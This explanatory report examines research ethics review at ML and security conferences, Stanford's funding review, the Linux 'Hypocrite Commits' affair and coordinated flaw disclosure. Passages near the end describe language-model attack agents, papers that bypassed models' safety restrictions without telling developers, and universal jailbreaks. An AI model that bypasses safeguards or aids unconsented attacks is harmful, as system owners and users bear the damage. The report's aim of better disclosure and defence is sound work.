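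### Which way the ICLR study could be wrong

Nishi and colleagues did not compare the flagged papers with similar unflagged papers, and some authors would have added a safety evaluation or tightened access to their data anyway. Counting only changes related to the reviewer's concern reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, so the share of authors who changed their work because of a flag is probably below 17%.

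Most of the other gaps could hide changes that authors made. Nishi and colleagues traced 446 of the 1,857 papers but could not find the other 1,411. Some of those authors may have dropped a project because of the flag. The share who acted would fall to 4% if none of them did anything about the concern, and rise to 80% if all of them gave up for ethical reasons. Neither extreme is believable, since authors abandon rejected papers for many reasons, but the range shows how much the estimate depends on the untraced papers.

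The search favoured projects that had stayed the same, because a paper that came back with new data and a new aim would have a different title and abstract and be harder to match with the original. The timing also favoured these projects, since about 44% of all the flags came from the 2026 round and Nishi and colleagues were already interviewing authors that April. Someone who had only touched up the introduction after a 2026 flag could have resubmitted within days, but anyone who had started collecting new data would probably not have finished by then.

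The 17% also leaves out accepted papers. ICLR presumably accepted most of the other 641 flagged papers, and their authors had to satisfy reviewers who still had some power over them. The study also couldn't detect authors who cleaned up a dataset before submitting because they expected objections. Both omissions make ethics review look weaker than it is.

Then there is the question of how many flags deserved a response. Nishi and colleagues counted every ticked box, and in six of the 25 histories they read, the practice in question had been in place before the flag. Reviewers tick the box mistakenly often enough that ACL Rolling Review's *ACL ARR Ethics Review Flagging Guidelines*, written for language technology conferences, list recurring patterns of false flags. If half of the 446 flags were mistaken and authors rightly ignored all of those, the 76 changes would amount to 34% of the valid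 ones. (The half is invented; nobody has measured it at ICLR.)

The interviews are too few to show what authors in general think, and they could be biased in either direction. People who had ignored an ethical concern had a reason to decline an interview, while people with a grievance against reviewers had a reason to accept one. This weakens the explanation of the results but doesn't affect the count of changed papers.

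On balance, the study is good evidence that when a flagged paper is not accepted at one conference and soon appears elsewhere, its authors have usually not changed the work in response. It can't show the overall effect of ethics review, and most of its flaws would make the effect look smaller than it is.

### Stanford's review before funding

By the time a conference reviewer sees a paper, the researchers have normally collected the data, built the system and run the experiments. Stanford University's Ethics and Society Review takes place earlier, and the university withholds grant money until the review is complete. It began in 2020 with proposals for grants from the university's institute for human-centred AI. *ESR* (Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues, 2021), written by the people who designed and ran the review, describes its first year.

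Researchers submit a short statement with their grant proposal. In the first part, they describe the main risks to society, to groups within it and to the rest of the world. In the second, they set out principles for reducing those risks and turn those principles into specific design decisions. Bernstein and colleagues added the second part after early applicants named possible harms but argued that these were unlikely, much as NeurIPS authors had played down the negative side of their work.

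The funder first selects proposals on merit. At least two academics from different fields then read each one, rate their concern from 1 to 5 and write comments. If the concern is high, the researchers must reply, and the exchange continues until the panel is satisfied. The panel can recommend against funding, but the funder makes the final decision. Grant holders are also supposed to revisit their commitments in their annual reports, which gives the university some influence over them after it has paid.

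The panel reviewed 41 proposals in the first year. It asked for a reply on all six large grants and on ten of the 35 small ones, and eventually supported every project. The panel asked one team planning AI tutors whether schools would use them to replace teachers, and the team committed to designing the system for use with a teacher in the room. Another team was developing sensors to detect stress at work, which an employer could use for surveillance. That team promised to explain the privacy protections and why they mattered in every paper it published.

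Bernstein and colleagues surveyed the lead researchers on the 35 small grants, and 23 answered. Fifty-eight percent said the review had influenced their project's design, and all were willing to go through it again. Bernstein had expected complaints about red tape, according to Stanford School of Humanities and Sciences' *New ethics and society review addresses ethical and societal impacts*. But 37% of the researchers whom the panel had not asked for a reply would go through the review again only if they had to.

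The 58% is much less reliable than the ICLR figure, and the two are not directly comparable. Researchers were reporting on themselves to a programme connected with their funding, although people outside the panel conducted the interviews. If none of the 12 who did not reply had been influenced, the share would be about 38%. There was no comparison group and no measure of respondents' earlier views, and a few had applied because they liked the idea of the review.

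Interviews with 16 of the researchers produced a lower figure. Four named a specific part of their research that they had changed, and two of those changes were significant. One engineering team was considering making privacy its main research question, with buildings as one application. Six researchers were too early in their work to name a change but expected the review to shape it. Five thought the review had changed nothing. The last had already collected the data that the panel was asking about, so it was too late to make changes.

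That last case is the best argument for asking early. Before a project starts, a team can switch datasets by editing a sentence in its proposal. Two years later, the same change may mean repeating every experiment, and the student who ran them may have left. If a reviewer objects at that point, adding a paragraph on limitations is easier than starting again.

Still, Stanford's review differs from conference review in more than its timing. It controls funding, its panel offers advice as well as criticism, and the researchers and reviewers work at the same university. Any of these differences might explain a better response. Early review also can't assess the risks of findings that no one has made yet. A team may only learn what its model can do after training it, so decisions about release need to be reviewed again at the end of the project.

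Stanford has continued the review. By November 2024 it had covered more than 160 proposals worth over $67 million, according to a letter from Stanford HAI (2024) to the National Science Foundation, a major US research funder. The review identified a risk of deliberate misuse in 61% of the institute's projects. In one, researchers who wanted to build a tool to predict the toxicity of new chemicals realised while writing their statement that others could use it to design poisons. They promised to monitor its use. When the panel wanted more, they consulted federal policymakers and other scientists, who had no adequate guidance. The letter contains no figures on how many teams kept their promises.

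The paper suggested that the foundation, which already asks applicants how their work could benefit society, should also ask how it could do harm. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues, 2021) had already noted that funders' criteria tend to refer only to benefits, so applicants have little reason to mention anything else. Nishi and colleagues similarly propose that conferences could require authors to submit a plan for ethical review before they can submit the full paper. This would reach researchers without grants, but conferences would have to read plans for many papers that never get written.

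### Carrying flags to the next conference

The main proposal from Nishi and colleagues would require fewer resources. Authors who resubmit a paper would confidentially tell the new conference that reviewers had flagged ethical concerns in the earlier version. They would name the type of concern and state whether they had changed the research or disputed the criticism. An independent ethics reviewer could then examine the issue. The ordinary reviewers would not learn the earlier scores or where the paper had been submitted. The new conference could disagree with the earlier one's judgment. An author who had promised to remove names from a dataset would expect someone to ask about it again.

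The proposal conflicts with current practice. NeurIPS tells reviewers not to seek out a resubmitted paper's earlier reviews, because this could reveal who wrote it. ICLR's reviews are public, so even a brief description of an old ethics flag might let reviewers find the original paper. Conferences would have to hide the disclosure from everyone who scores the work.

Re-examining flagged papers when they are resubmitted would also take many reviewers. If ICLR's 2026 flags follow the pattern of earlier years, roughly 800 of those 1,100 papers were not accepted. NeurIPS asks each ethics reviewer to take up to five papers, so re-examining all 800 once would need about 160 reviewers. Many would spend their time on mistaken flags, and researchers would have to defend those papers at every conference they tried. Some reviewers might stop raising minor concerns if they knew that a student would face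 the same flag at the next conference.

Enforcement would depend mostly on authors' honesty. A conference could check the public record for old ICLR flags, but most papers that NeurIPS or ICML rejected have no such record. Authors could also avoid the question by choosing a conference that doesn't ask it, or by posting the paper and the model online without submitting them anywhere.

Conferences could reduce the burden by carrying over only the flags that an ethics reviewer had confirmed. At NeurIPS in 2022, this would have affected at most 31 papers instead of 474.

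## Ethics rules at computer security conferences after the Linux kernel experiment

Computer security researchers study attacks, so they have argued about harm for longer than machine learning researchers have. Leading security conferences still had few formal ethics procedures in November 2020, when one accepted a paper about an experiment on people who had not agreed to take part. The conferences have since set up ethics committees, and one required an ethics section for two years before dropping the requirement.

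### The "Hypocrite Commits" experiment

In 2020, researchers at the University of Minnesota wanted to show that an outsider could get a security flaw into important open-source software by hiding it in a small, helpful-looking change. They chose the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that runs most web servers and every Android phone. They sent flawed patches (proposed code changes) under false names to the developers who maintain the kernel, without asking anyone's consent. The researchers said they had stepped in before any flawed patch could enter the code. The university's ethics board decided that the project did not count as research on human subjects, and the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy (IEEE S&P) accepted the paper, known as "Hypocrite Commits", for its 2021 conference.

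The maintainers saw the study as an experiment on them. In April 2021 another member of the same research group submitted poor patches that looked like a second round of it. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior kernel maintainer, announced that he would refuse contributions from the entire university and remove its earlier ones. The computer science department suspended this line of research and promised to investigate how the university had approved it. Within a week, the researchers had apologised and withdrawn the paper. Kernel developers then rechecked more than 400 of the university's earlier contributions and found that most were sound.

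The ethics board and the conference's reviewers had both let the project through, but the Linux maintainers stopped it. They had leverage because anyone who does research on Linux needs their cooperation, and because the dispute was public. However, the ban applied to everyone at the university, including people who had no part in the project, and the maintainers had to do the rechecking themselves.

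Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues (2026), in *Reflection, Education, Consistency*, traced how ethics rules developed at the four top security conferences: IEEE S&P, USENIX Security, ACM CCS and NDSS. They analysed 99 calls for papers and 37 review forms, and interviewed ten senior and ten junior researchers. Nine interviewees named the Minnesota paper as a reason for the growing attention to ethics. One senior researcher called it only a catalyst and pointed to a broader change in society. Others mentioned the growth of the conferences, where submissions have more than doubled since 2020. Program committees once discussed every paper in one room, where somebody could raise an ethical concern, but with thousands of submissions they need a procedure. The scandal probably had more effect on when the conferences acted than on whether they acted.

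### The Menlo Report

The main ethical framework in the field is much older than the Minnesota experiment. In 2009, researchers were arguing about botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers, and whether it was acceptable to infiltrate one in order to study it. Their debate led to the Menlo Report, which the US Department of Homeland Security published in 2012 as guidance for all research on information and communication technology. It has four principles:

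- Respect for persons: researchers should treat people as able to decide for themselves, which usually means getting their informed consent.
- Beneficence: researchers should minimise harm and weigh what remains against the benefits.
- Justice: the same people should not carry all the risks while others get the benefits.
- Respect for law and public interest: researchers should obey the law and be open about what they do.

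These principles can conflict. The Minnesota researchers could argue under beneficence that exposing a weakness in the kernel's review process would protect many users while doing little harm. But the principle of respect for persons gave the maintainers a right to refuse, whatever the benefits. Warning them would have spoiled the test by putting them on guard, which is why experiments that rely on deception need more outside scrutiny than others.

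Few authors would have learned about the Menlo Report from a conference. Hantke and colleagues found that USENIX Security first put a sentence about ethics in its call for papers in 2013, followed by NDSS in 2015 and the other two conferences in 2017. IEEE S&P was the first of the four to mention the Menlo Report, in 2022, ten years after its publication. Interviewees who knew the report found it hard to act on and too focused on the problems of its time.

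### Research ethics committees

IEEE S&P and USENIX Security each set up a research ethics committee in 2022, and NDSS now has one too. CCS leaves ethical questions to the senior reviewers in charge of each subject area. USENIX Security's first committee was a semi-formal group of 15 experienced reviewers whom the chairs asked to look at difficult cases.

As at NeurIPS, reviewers flag papers and the committee can only advise. One or two members read each flagged paper and question the authors through the submission system. Authors can often settle a concern at this stage, for example by showing that they reported a flaw to the software's maker before submitting, but they can't undo the mistreatment of participants.

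Interviewees valued the committees but described several weaknesses. A committee only sees papers that reviewers flag, and a reviewer absorbed in the technical content may overlook a problem. One interviewee suggested also sending the committee a random sample of unflagged papers. Committee members also tend to come from the same field as the authors. In 2025, USENIX Security paired philosophers with technical members, and two interviewees approved of this.

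The more basic weakness is that such a committee would have seen the Minnesota paper only after the maintainers had received the patches. Three junior researchers wanted to consult a committee while still planning a study, but at least four senior ones thought there weren't enough people to offer this. Two senior interviewees said researchers once had a service for such questions. It closed because few people used it, and because those who most need advice may not realise they have an ethical problem.

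A paper rejected on ethical grounds may still be published elsewhere. One interviewee had seen a paper rejected for this reason at one of the four conferences and accepted at another, much as flagged ICLR papers reappeared elsewhere with little change. Some conferences have instead published a controversial paper with a statement of concern on its first page. Supporters consider this a warning to others. Critics say that it sets a precedent, and that most people read the preprint, which lacks the statement.

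### More papers mention ethics

Hantke and colleagues also searched for ethics vocabulary in papers published at the four conferences since 2000. It was rare until the late 2000s, but by 2024 it appeared in 22.3% of papers. USENIX Security had the highest share, at 28.3%, and CCS the lowest, at 16.5%. They stopped at 2024 because USENIX Security made ethics sections compulsory the following year, so later counts would partly reflect compliance with the rule.

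The researchers built the vocabulary by taking text from sections with "ethic" in the heading, extracting its characteristic terms statistically, and editing the list by hand. They counted a paper if it contained at least one of the terms.

That makes the 22.3% weak evidence of how carefully researchers treat ethics. One sentence about board approval counts as much as a page explaining why the team abandoned a risky test. Studies of human participants normally mention ethics approval, so the share would rise if conferences accepted more of them, even if researchers' habits stayed the same. Reviewers may also have asked for some of the ethics passages. Hantke and colleagues acknowledge most of these problems and use the count only as background to the interviews.

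The method can't detect ethical problems like those in the Minnesota paper. That paper had a passage on ethical considerations, including the board's decision, so a keyword search would have counted it among the papers that address ethics.

### USENIX Security's mandate

USENIX Security required an ethics section in every paper submitted to its 2025 conference. Program chairs had found that the papers with the worst problems often came from authors who didn't realise that ethics applied to their work. A rule covering only sensitive research would miss these authors, because they would exempt themselves.

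Many people were unprepared for the requirement. Hantke and colleagues report that it led to the rejection of over 20% of submissions in the first of the year's two rounds, mainly because of missing ethics sections. The chairs, quoted in Doupé's (2025) talk *An Analysis of the Peer Review Process in Security*, give a lower figure for the whole year. They rejected 350 of 2,385 submissions (14.7%) for breaking the submission policies, 245 in the first round and 105 in the second.

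The two accounts can both be right. A rate above 20% would mean that the first round had fewer than 1,225 submissions. That is plausible, because 1,225 is about half of the year's total. The rate in the second round would then have been about 9% at most.

The chairs rejected these papers administratively, on form, so a careful study could be rejected for lacking an ethics section while a harmful one that included it went on to review. The 350 also include papers that broke any other submission policy, and the conference had introduced a policy on sharing code and data that year. "Over 20%" is therefore the rate for all administrative rejections in one round, and the share due to ethics sections alone must be lower unless no paper broke any other rule.

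Some of the confusion was probably the organisers' fault. In the summary of changes in its August 2024 call for papers, issued shortly before the first deadline, USENIX offered authors an "extra page to discuss ethics considerations". It called the discussion mandatory in a later version of the summary. For the second round, USENIX specified the section's exact title and its place just before the references, and listed both requirements among the changes since the first round. Rejections then fell by more than half. Authors had learned to include the section, but the fall doesn't show whether their research had become safer.

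For 2026, USENIX asked for more substance, expecting authors to identify everyone whom the research or its publication might affect, describe the possible harms, list which they had reduced and which remained, and explain why they had decided to go ahead. Authors could use another method if they justified it. USENIX also warned that approval from a university board is not enough, because such boards are not expected to know computer security well, and that sometimes the most ethical choice is not to do the research or not to publish it. Both warnings apply to the Minnesota case. However, the chairs could still reject a paper without review if its ethics appendix had the wrong name.

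USENIX then dropped the mandate and only "strongly encouraged" an ethics appendix in its call for the 2027 conference. Reviewers still assess the ethics of every submission and can ask for more information, and the chairs can still reject a paper on ethical grounds. The organisers now expect most papers to need little ethical analysis and want to reserve serious effort for work with new or substantial risks. USENIX dated this version of the call 7 July 2026, and the conference sent its first decisions to authors only this week. Once the papers are out, counting how many include an ethics appendix would be a better test of whether the two-year mandate created a habit than surveying authors.

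### Reflection and copied text

More than half of the 20 interviewees told Hantke and colleagues that ethics sections helped them reflect on their research. One had thought more about ethics for USENIX Security 2025 than for any other conference, and now uses that analysis as a starting point for new papers. Several thought junior researchers could learn from the ethics sections in other papers. They also thought the sections took little effort, since a paper with no ethical issues only needs to explain briefly why it has none.

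Other authors treated the ethics section as paperwork. Two junior interviewees had copied text from other papers or used a language model to write it. Some researchers, in areas such as cryptography, did not know what to write. A senior interviewee expected strict enforcement to make such paperwork more common, and compared it to complicated password rules, which led people to reuse passwords and choose weaker ones. One program chair said that almost everyone they had talked to hated the requirement, mostly because of the automatic rejections.

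Twenty interviews can't establish whether reflection or copying is more common. People who care about ethics were probably more willing to be interviewed, and most people would rather tell a researcher that they reflected than that they copied. Two of the ten junior researchers admitted copying anyway, which suggests that it is fairly widespread. The positive accounts also describe only what people thought. Someone who reflects while writing up a finished study can use the lesson next time, as the researcher quoted above intends to, but Hantke and colleagues did not check whether anyone's later projects were different.

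Interviewees also rated possible improvements on a scale from 1 to 5. Bringing outside ethics experts into the committees and providing guidance for particular research methods both scored 4.60. A badge for papers with especially thorough ethical reasoning scored 2.45, because interviewees doubted anyone could award it fairly. The interviewers told them to ignore feasibility, so these ratings overstate what an overworked conference could adopt.

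Half of the interviewees complained that conferences change their rules from year to year, and many wanted a stable standard for the whole field. Hantke and colleagues recommend a shared ethics body and have started a public wiki of policies. They also recommend keeping the ethics section compulsory, with clearly defined exceptions. Authors would answer four short questions about who could be affected, how, what they did about it and why they went ahead, and could then declare that their paper needs no further discussion. This would prompt authors to consider ethics even if they don't realise it applies to them, without making cryptographers write a full page, but the questions would be just as easy to answer carelessly.

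### AI agents built to attack computer systems

Some of the security research with the clearest potential for misuse is now about AI. Researchers build agents that use a language model to plan and carry out attacks on computer systems. These agents are usually meant for penetration testing, in which a system's owner has someone attack it to find its weaknesses. But a criminal who obtains one can use it to attack a system without the owner's consent.

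In *Recognition Without Mitigation*, Happe and Cito (2026) audited 54 papers that presented such agents between 2023 and 2026. They derived their criteria from the Menlo Report and the 2026 rules of six security conferences. The first author coded the papers, two language models coded them again as a check, and both authors settled the disagreements. The table shows some of the results.

| What the paper reported | Papers | Share |
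|---|---|---|
| Protection for the researchers' own test environment | 49 | 91% |
| The possibility of misuse | 31 | 57% |
| Public release of the source code | 21 | 39% |
| A separate ethics section | 20 | 37% |
| Advice for defenders, general or specific | 17 | 31% |
| At least one concrete measure against misuse | 8 | 15% |

Almost all the researchers took care to keep the agent from escaping or damaging anything during the experiment. Such safeguards don't protect the public once somebody else has the agent. Happe and Cito counted three kinds of concrete measure against misuse: reporting a flaw or a bypassed safeguard to the company responsible, restricting access to the agent for security reasons, and giving defenders advice specific to AI attackers. Of the 31 papers that acknowledged possible misuse, seven had at least one such measure, nine had only general security advice, and 15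 had neither.

Papers that released the source code or the agent's instructions mentioned misuse more often (19 of 27, or 70%) than papers that released neither (12 of 27, or 44%). Nine of the 54 papers bypassed a language model's safety restrictions, and none mentioned reporting this to the model's developer. Security researchers routinely report ordinary software flaws in private, but they do not yet seem to do the same for flaws in a model's safeguards.

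The 15% figure depends on a strict definition of a precaution. Twenty-three papers contained no information about whether the agent was available, and some of those researchers may have kept it private on purpose. Counting every unreleased agent and general security advice as precautions raises the share to 70%. The true share is somewhere between the two figures. General advice may be appropriate in many cases, since most of the agents relied on known weaknesses that ordinary security measures would fix. Happe and Cito stress that they measured what the papers reported, so a team that took a precaution without reporting it would count as having taken none.

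The audit also does not test the new conference rules, because most of the papers predate the 2026 requirements and many are preprints that no conference had reviewed. It shows what researchers wrote when few rules applied to them. Happe and Cito doubt that the rules will close the gap, because an author can satisfy most of them by describing possible harms. Even USENIX's 2026 rules, the most demanding of the six, allowed authors to list a harm as unmitigated and explain why they went ahead. Happe and Cito want conferences to ask authors directly what they did to prevent misuse, how they released the agent and how defenders can protect themselves.

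Conferences also give researchers a reason to release such agents. For 2027, USENIX still requires an appendix on sharing code and data, and accepts papers on condition that everything that can be public is public. It allows exceptions where criminals could use the material, but authors must justify them in writing. Authors who release an agent need not discuss the risk unless a reviewer asks.

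## Private reporting of flaws, from software security to AI models

Happe and Cito found nine papers in which researchers bypassed a model's safeguards but did not mention reporting this to its developer. With ordinary software, someone who finds a flaw usually tells the developer first and withholds the details until a fix exists or a deadline has passed. This practice, called coordinated disclosure, is one of the best-established precautions among people who work outside large companies, but appeals to conscience were not enough to establish it.

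### From private report to publication

Project Zero is a Google team that looks for serious flaws in widely used software, including Google's own. From 2021 until 13 November 2026 it followed a "90+30" rule. The vendor, meaning the company or project responsible for the software, had 90 days to release a fix, and users then had 30 days to install it. In an example from Project Zero's *90+30 policy*, the vendor takes 47 days:

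- Day 0: the researcher privately sends the vendor a technical description of the flaw and states the deadline.
- Day 47: the vendor releases a fix.
- Days 47 to 77: users install the update while the details stay private.
- Day 77: the researcher publishes the details.

If the fix had taken 83 days, Project Zero would have published on day 113. If the vendor had no fix by day 90, Project Zero published anyway, unless the vendor committed to releasing one within another 14 days. Project Zero (2019) reported extending the deadline as an exception in ten of 2,103 cases, in an explanation of the policy last updated in July 2025. These included the processor flaws Spectre and Meltdown, for which it waited 216 days.

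The vendor gets a detailed report and time to act before criminals can read it. The finder can eventually publish and get public credit, and sometimes receives a cash reward, known as a bug bounty. But each side has a reason to break the arrangement. The vendor can ignore the report, since a fix costs money and nobody outside knows about the flaw. A finder who waits can lose the credit to someone who publishes first.

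Finders also take a legal risk. Probing someone else's system may breach its terms of service or a law against hacking, and reporting the flaw privately reveals the finder's identity to the owner. Some companies therefore offer a safe harbour, a promise not to sue or ban researchers who test a system in good faith and follow stated rules.

### Evidence that deadlines speed up fixes

For more than a decade before Project Zero, Google's researchers let vendors decide when to publish flaws. Many fixes took more than six months, and some vendors never fixed the flaw. These vendors knew their users were at risk, but they faced few consequences for delay while the flaw stayed secret. A publication deadline gives even vendors that don't care about that risk a reason to act sooner.

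The best-known statistical study is *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010), which used records from CERT/CC, a centre that coordinates reports between finders and vendors, and from the security site SecurityFocus. Once a flaw was public, the chance that its vendor would release a patch at any given moment was nearly two and a half times as high. Suppose a vendor has a 1% chance of releasing a patch on any day while the flaw is secret. The average wait is then 100 days, and raising the chance to 2.5% cuts it to 40. (The 1% is invented.)

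However, people don't choose at random which flaws to publish. If they tend to publish flaws that attackers are already using, vendors would have hurried to fix those anyway. The result is also about publication itself, whereas a deadline is meant to work by threatening publication.

Between February 2015 and July 2025, Project Zero counted 1,927 flaws subject to its disclosure deadline. Vendors fixed 1,629 of them (85%) within 90 days and another 238 within the 14-day extension. Project Zero published the other 60 without a fix. It also reports that one vendor's response became 40% faster over seven years and that another doubled the frequency of its security updates.

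These results are impressive compared with the earlier decade, but they probably overstate the benefit to users as a whole. The count leaves out reports that vendors declined to fix, and there was no comparison group. Project Zero also acknowledges that some vendors prioritized its reports over others that had no deadline, so some of the speed may have come from delaying fixes for equally serious flaws reported by others.

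A released fix may also take a long time to reach anyone. Willis (2025) noted that a chip maker's patch protects nobody until phone makers build it into their own updates and users install them. Project Zero therefore began a trial in which it announces each report within about a week of making it, without giving details of the flaw. By early November 2026, the resulting list, *Reporting Transparency*, had fix times for 57 flaws reported that year, but for 46 of them it had no date on which the first user's device was known to be protected. Six more flaws had passed the deadline unfixed, five of them in Google's own products.

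There is also some evidence against publishing early. Help Net Security's *The effectiveness of vulnerability disclosure and exploit development* describes an analysis of 473 flaws that attackers had exploited. Publishing working attack code before a patch was available gave criminals a head start and did not make companies treat the problem as urgent. But the sample leaves out every flaw that a vendor fixed in time to prevent an attack, which is where a deadline does the most good. Both findings could be true if vendors hurry to patch before publication but don't work much faster after it.

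### What is different about AI models

Coordinated disclosure is based on the assumptions that a flaw is confined to one product, that the vendor can fix it, and that everyone agrees it is a flaw. All three assumptions are often false for AI models.

A jailbreak is a way to get a model to do something its safeguards should prevent. A universal jailbreak works for many kinds of harmful request and may also work on models from several companies. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* cites research that found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four frontier models by combining simple, publicly known techniques. Someone who finds a jailbreak and wants to act responsibly may have to contact every affected developer, and one of them may fix the problem and reveal it to the public before the others have started work on it.

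It is also harder to tell whether a flaw in a model has been fixed. A programmer can often correct a software bug by changing a few lines and then check that the attack no longer works. A model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, so a jailbreak might work one time in 20. Blocking its exact wording may also leave a paraphrase that works just as well. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) adds that companies change hosted models without users noticing, so the person who found a flaw may be unable to reproduce it or tell whether anyone has fixed it.

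Many AI flaws aren't security bugs. A hiring model that ranks women lower can harm far more people than an obscure software bug, even without an attacker or a security vulnerability. For this reason, Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee proposed a separate disclosure process in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*. According to Longpre and colleagues, AI companies often exclude harmful content and misuse from their bug bounties and send those reports through other channels.

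Open-weight models are the hardest case for private reporting. A company that hosts its model can add a filter for all users at once, but the developer of an open-weight model can't change the copies that people have already downloaded. A private report can still help the developer improve the next version and help companies that run the model add filters. Once they have had time to do so, delaying publication further achieves little, because the copies on private machines won't be patched. Whenever the flaw is published, people who rely on those copies will learn of the risk, and attackers will learn what works.

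### FLARE-AI

In 2025 Longpre and many collaborators proposed a system for reporting flaws in general-purpose AI. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) lists its four parts: a standard report form, legal wording that companies could adopt to protect researchers, bounties for flaws, and a central organisation to pass reports to everyone affected. CMU, which hosts CERT/CC, traces the idea to a 2024 workshop on outside evaluation of AI.

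FLARE-AI, presented in 2026, is software that handles the form and part of the coordination. To design it, Longpre and colleagues compared 12 existing reporting systems and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. The systems' forms ranged from seven to 53 fields, and only three systems accepted anonymous reports. Many AI researchers the team spoke to did not know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels, or could not tell which channel applied to which flaw. Coordinators such as CERT/CC were even less well known.

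Someone reporting a flaw through FLARE-AI first answers three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If the last answer is yes, the form stops and directs the person to the proper authorities, because possessing or sending the evidence can be a crime. Otherwise, the form shows only the questions that fit the case. Six fields are required, and the person can fill in up to 30.

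The reporter can then download the report or send it to several developers, coordinators and incident databases at once. FLARE-AI suggests recipients based on the models named in the report. It does not store reports centrally, which avoids creating a collection of unfixed flaws that someone could steal.

So far, uptake consists mainly of commitments from several organisations to receive reports. Security researchers have also tried early versions by filing flaws they had found before. MIT's *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* describes the website as a running demo. No published figures show how many people have used it to report a flaw or how many flaws developers fixed as a result. Longpre and colleagues leave its effect on reporting rates to future research, and warn that small developers may find it harder than large companies to connect to the system. A student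 who releases a modified model, for example, seldom has a security inbox or anyone to read it.

### Legal protection and reporting habits

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have channels for security reports, but these don't guarantee safe harbour, since a company can accept a report and still close the sender's account. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* forbids researchers to deceive its staff, demand payment as a condition of disclosure, or break any applicable law. These conditions are ordinary, though the last is awkward for a researcher who isn't sure how the law treats probing a model. Nobody seems to keep a current list of which AI companies promise safe harbour, or whether the promise covers jailbreaks as well as security bugs. Whether it covers jailbreaks matters more for academics, since testing a model's safeguards usually means asking it for things the terms of service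 forbid.

There also seems to be no good estimate of how often academics notify developers before publishing a flaw in an AI model. Happe and Cito's nine papers are too few to provide one and come from a single specialty. Longpre and colleagues write that many jailbreaks appear first on social media, but give no count. They also describe researchers who came to them with a flaw affecting several companies and asked where to report it. Because those researchers already wanted to take the precaution, a clear way to report flaws would help them more than another argument about responsibility. People who ask such questions are more conscientious than average, however, so they can't represent the whole field.

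A conference could measure this easily. Some already include disclosure rules in their calls for papers, and they could ask authors who attacked a named model for the date they told its developer about the attack.

### The flood of reports in 2026

Practitioners outside frontier labs, such as the developer of the open-source agent OpenClaw, also receive reports of flaws. In 2026, AI models began to find software flaws much faster than people could fix them, and open-source projects, many of them run by volunteers, received a large share of the reports.

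Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security*, report that an Anthropic model found 22 flaws in Firefox in two weeks. Mozilla, which makes the browser, rated 14 of them as high severity, almost a fifth of the number of high-severity flaws it fixed in all of 2025. In April Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations a stronger model to search important software for flaws. Anthropic also reports flaws to open-source projects and publishes running totals. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, gives the figures for May, and Anthropic (2026) gives those for November.

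| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |

Maintainers had acknowledged 3,635 of the reports by November. The 12% is low partly because many reports were recent, but age doesn't explain all of it. Every flaw reported by 22 May had been with its maintainer for more than five months. Even if all 629 patches belonged to that group, they would cover only 39% of it. (Anthropic has since removed duplicates from its totals, so the real ceiling may be somewhat higher.)

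Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck is harsher. His *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) compares the 217 findings marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger with a total of 37,966. That would be a fix rate of 0.6%, but most of the 37,966 are candidates that Anthropic has never sent to anyone, so maintainers can't be blamed for not fixing them. The German site KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) also checked the criticism against Anthropic's figures and found it only partly justified, noting that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco patch their own products without appearing in the ledger. Still, Anthropic's ledger and its headline figures give very different numbers of fixes. If the ledger's 217 is correct, maintainers have fixed 4% of reported flaws.

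Garrity's point about the burden on maintainers is better supported. Outside security firms had confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed, but that rate includes duplicates and bugs that maintainers are unlikely to fix. Another 3,225 of the 5,087 reports went to maintainers without this independent check, some at the maintainers' request. In October Anthropic launched OSS Scanner, a service that sends findings straight to projects that sign up. By then Anthropic had found over 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities and had been able to review only about 6,000, according to its *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). At curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, maintainers decided that 19 of 34 published scanner reports did not describe vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low severity and had yet to assess nine. Even the rejected reports take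 work, because somebody has to read them and test their claims.

The curl project had already closed its bug bounty in January 2026, after the prospect of payment attracted a stream of worthless AI-written reports. Bounties were meant to reward scarce skill and patience, but when anyone can generate a plausible report in minutes, they mostly bring in more reports. Other maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed time to design patches. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise, and OpenAI has a five-stage response* that OpenAI has proposed a five-stage process, based on work with the programming language PHP, in which maintainers decide who learns of a flaw first.

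### Shorter deadlines

In November, Project Zero and Anthropic both decided that 90 days was too long. Under Project Zero's new rule (Silvanovich, 2026, *Policy and Disclosure*), the team publishes each flaw a fixed number of days after reporting it, whether or not a fix exists. The limit is 90 days now and will fall to 60 in February 2027 and 30 in January 2028. The table applies each rule to the two fix times used above.

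| Rule | Fix on day 47 | Fix on day 83 |
|---|---|---|
| 90+30, until November 2026 | Public on day 77 | Public on day 113 |
| 90 days, now | Public on day 90 | Public on day 90 |
| 60 days, from February 2027 | Public on day 60 | Public on day 60, 23 days before the fix |
| 30 days, from January 2028 | Public on day 30, 17 days before the fix | Public on day 30, 53 days before the fix |

Silvanovich gives two main reasons. AI has made attackers more likely to find the same flaw while the vendor is still working on it. It also lets them work out a flaw from its patch almost immediately, so withholding the details for a month while users install the update no longer hides the flaw. Project Zero also now finds several flaws a week in products where it used to find a few a year, and it can't negotiate over each one.

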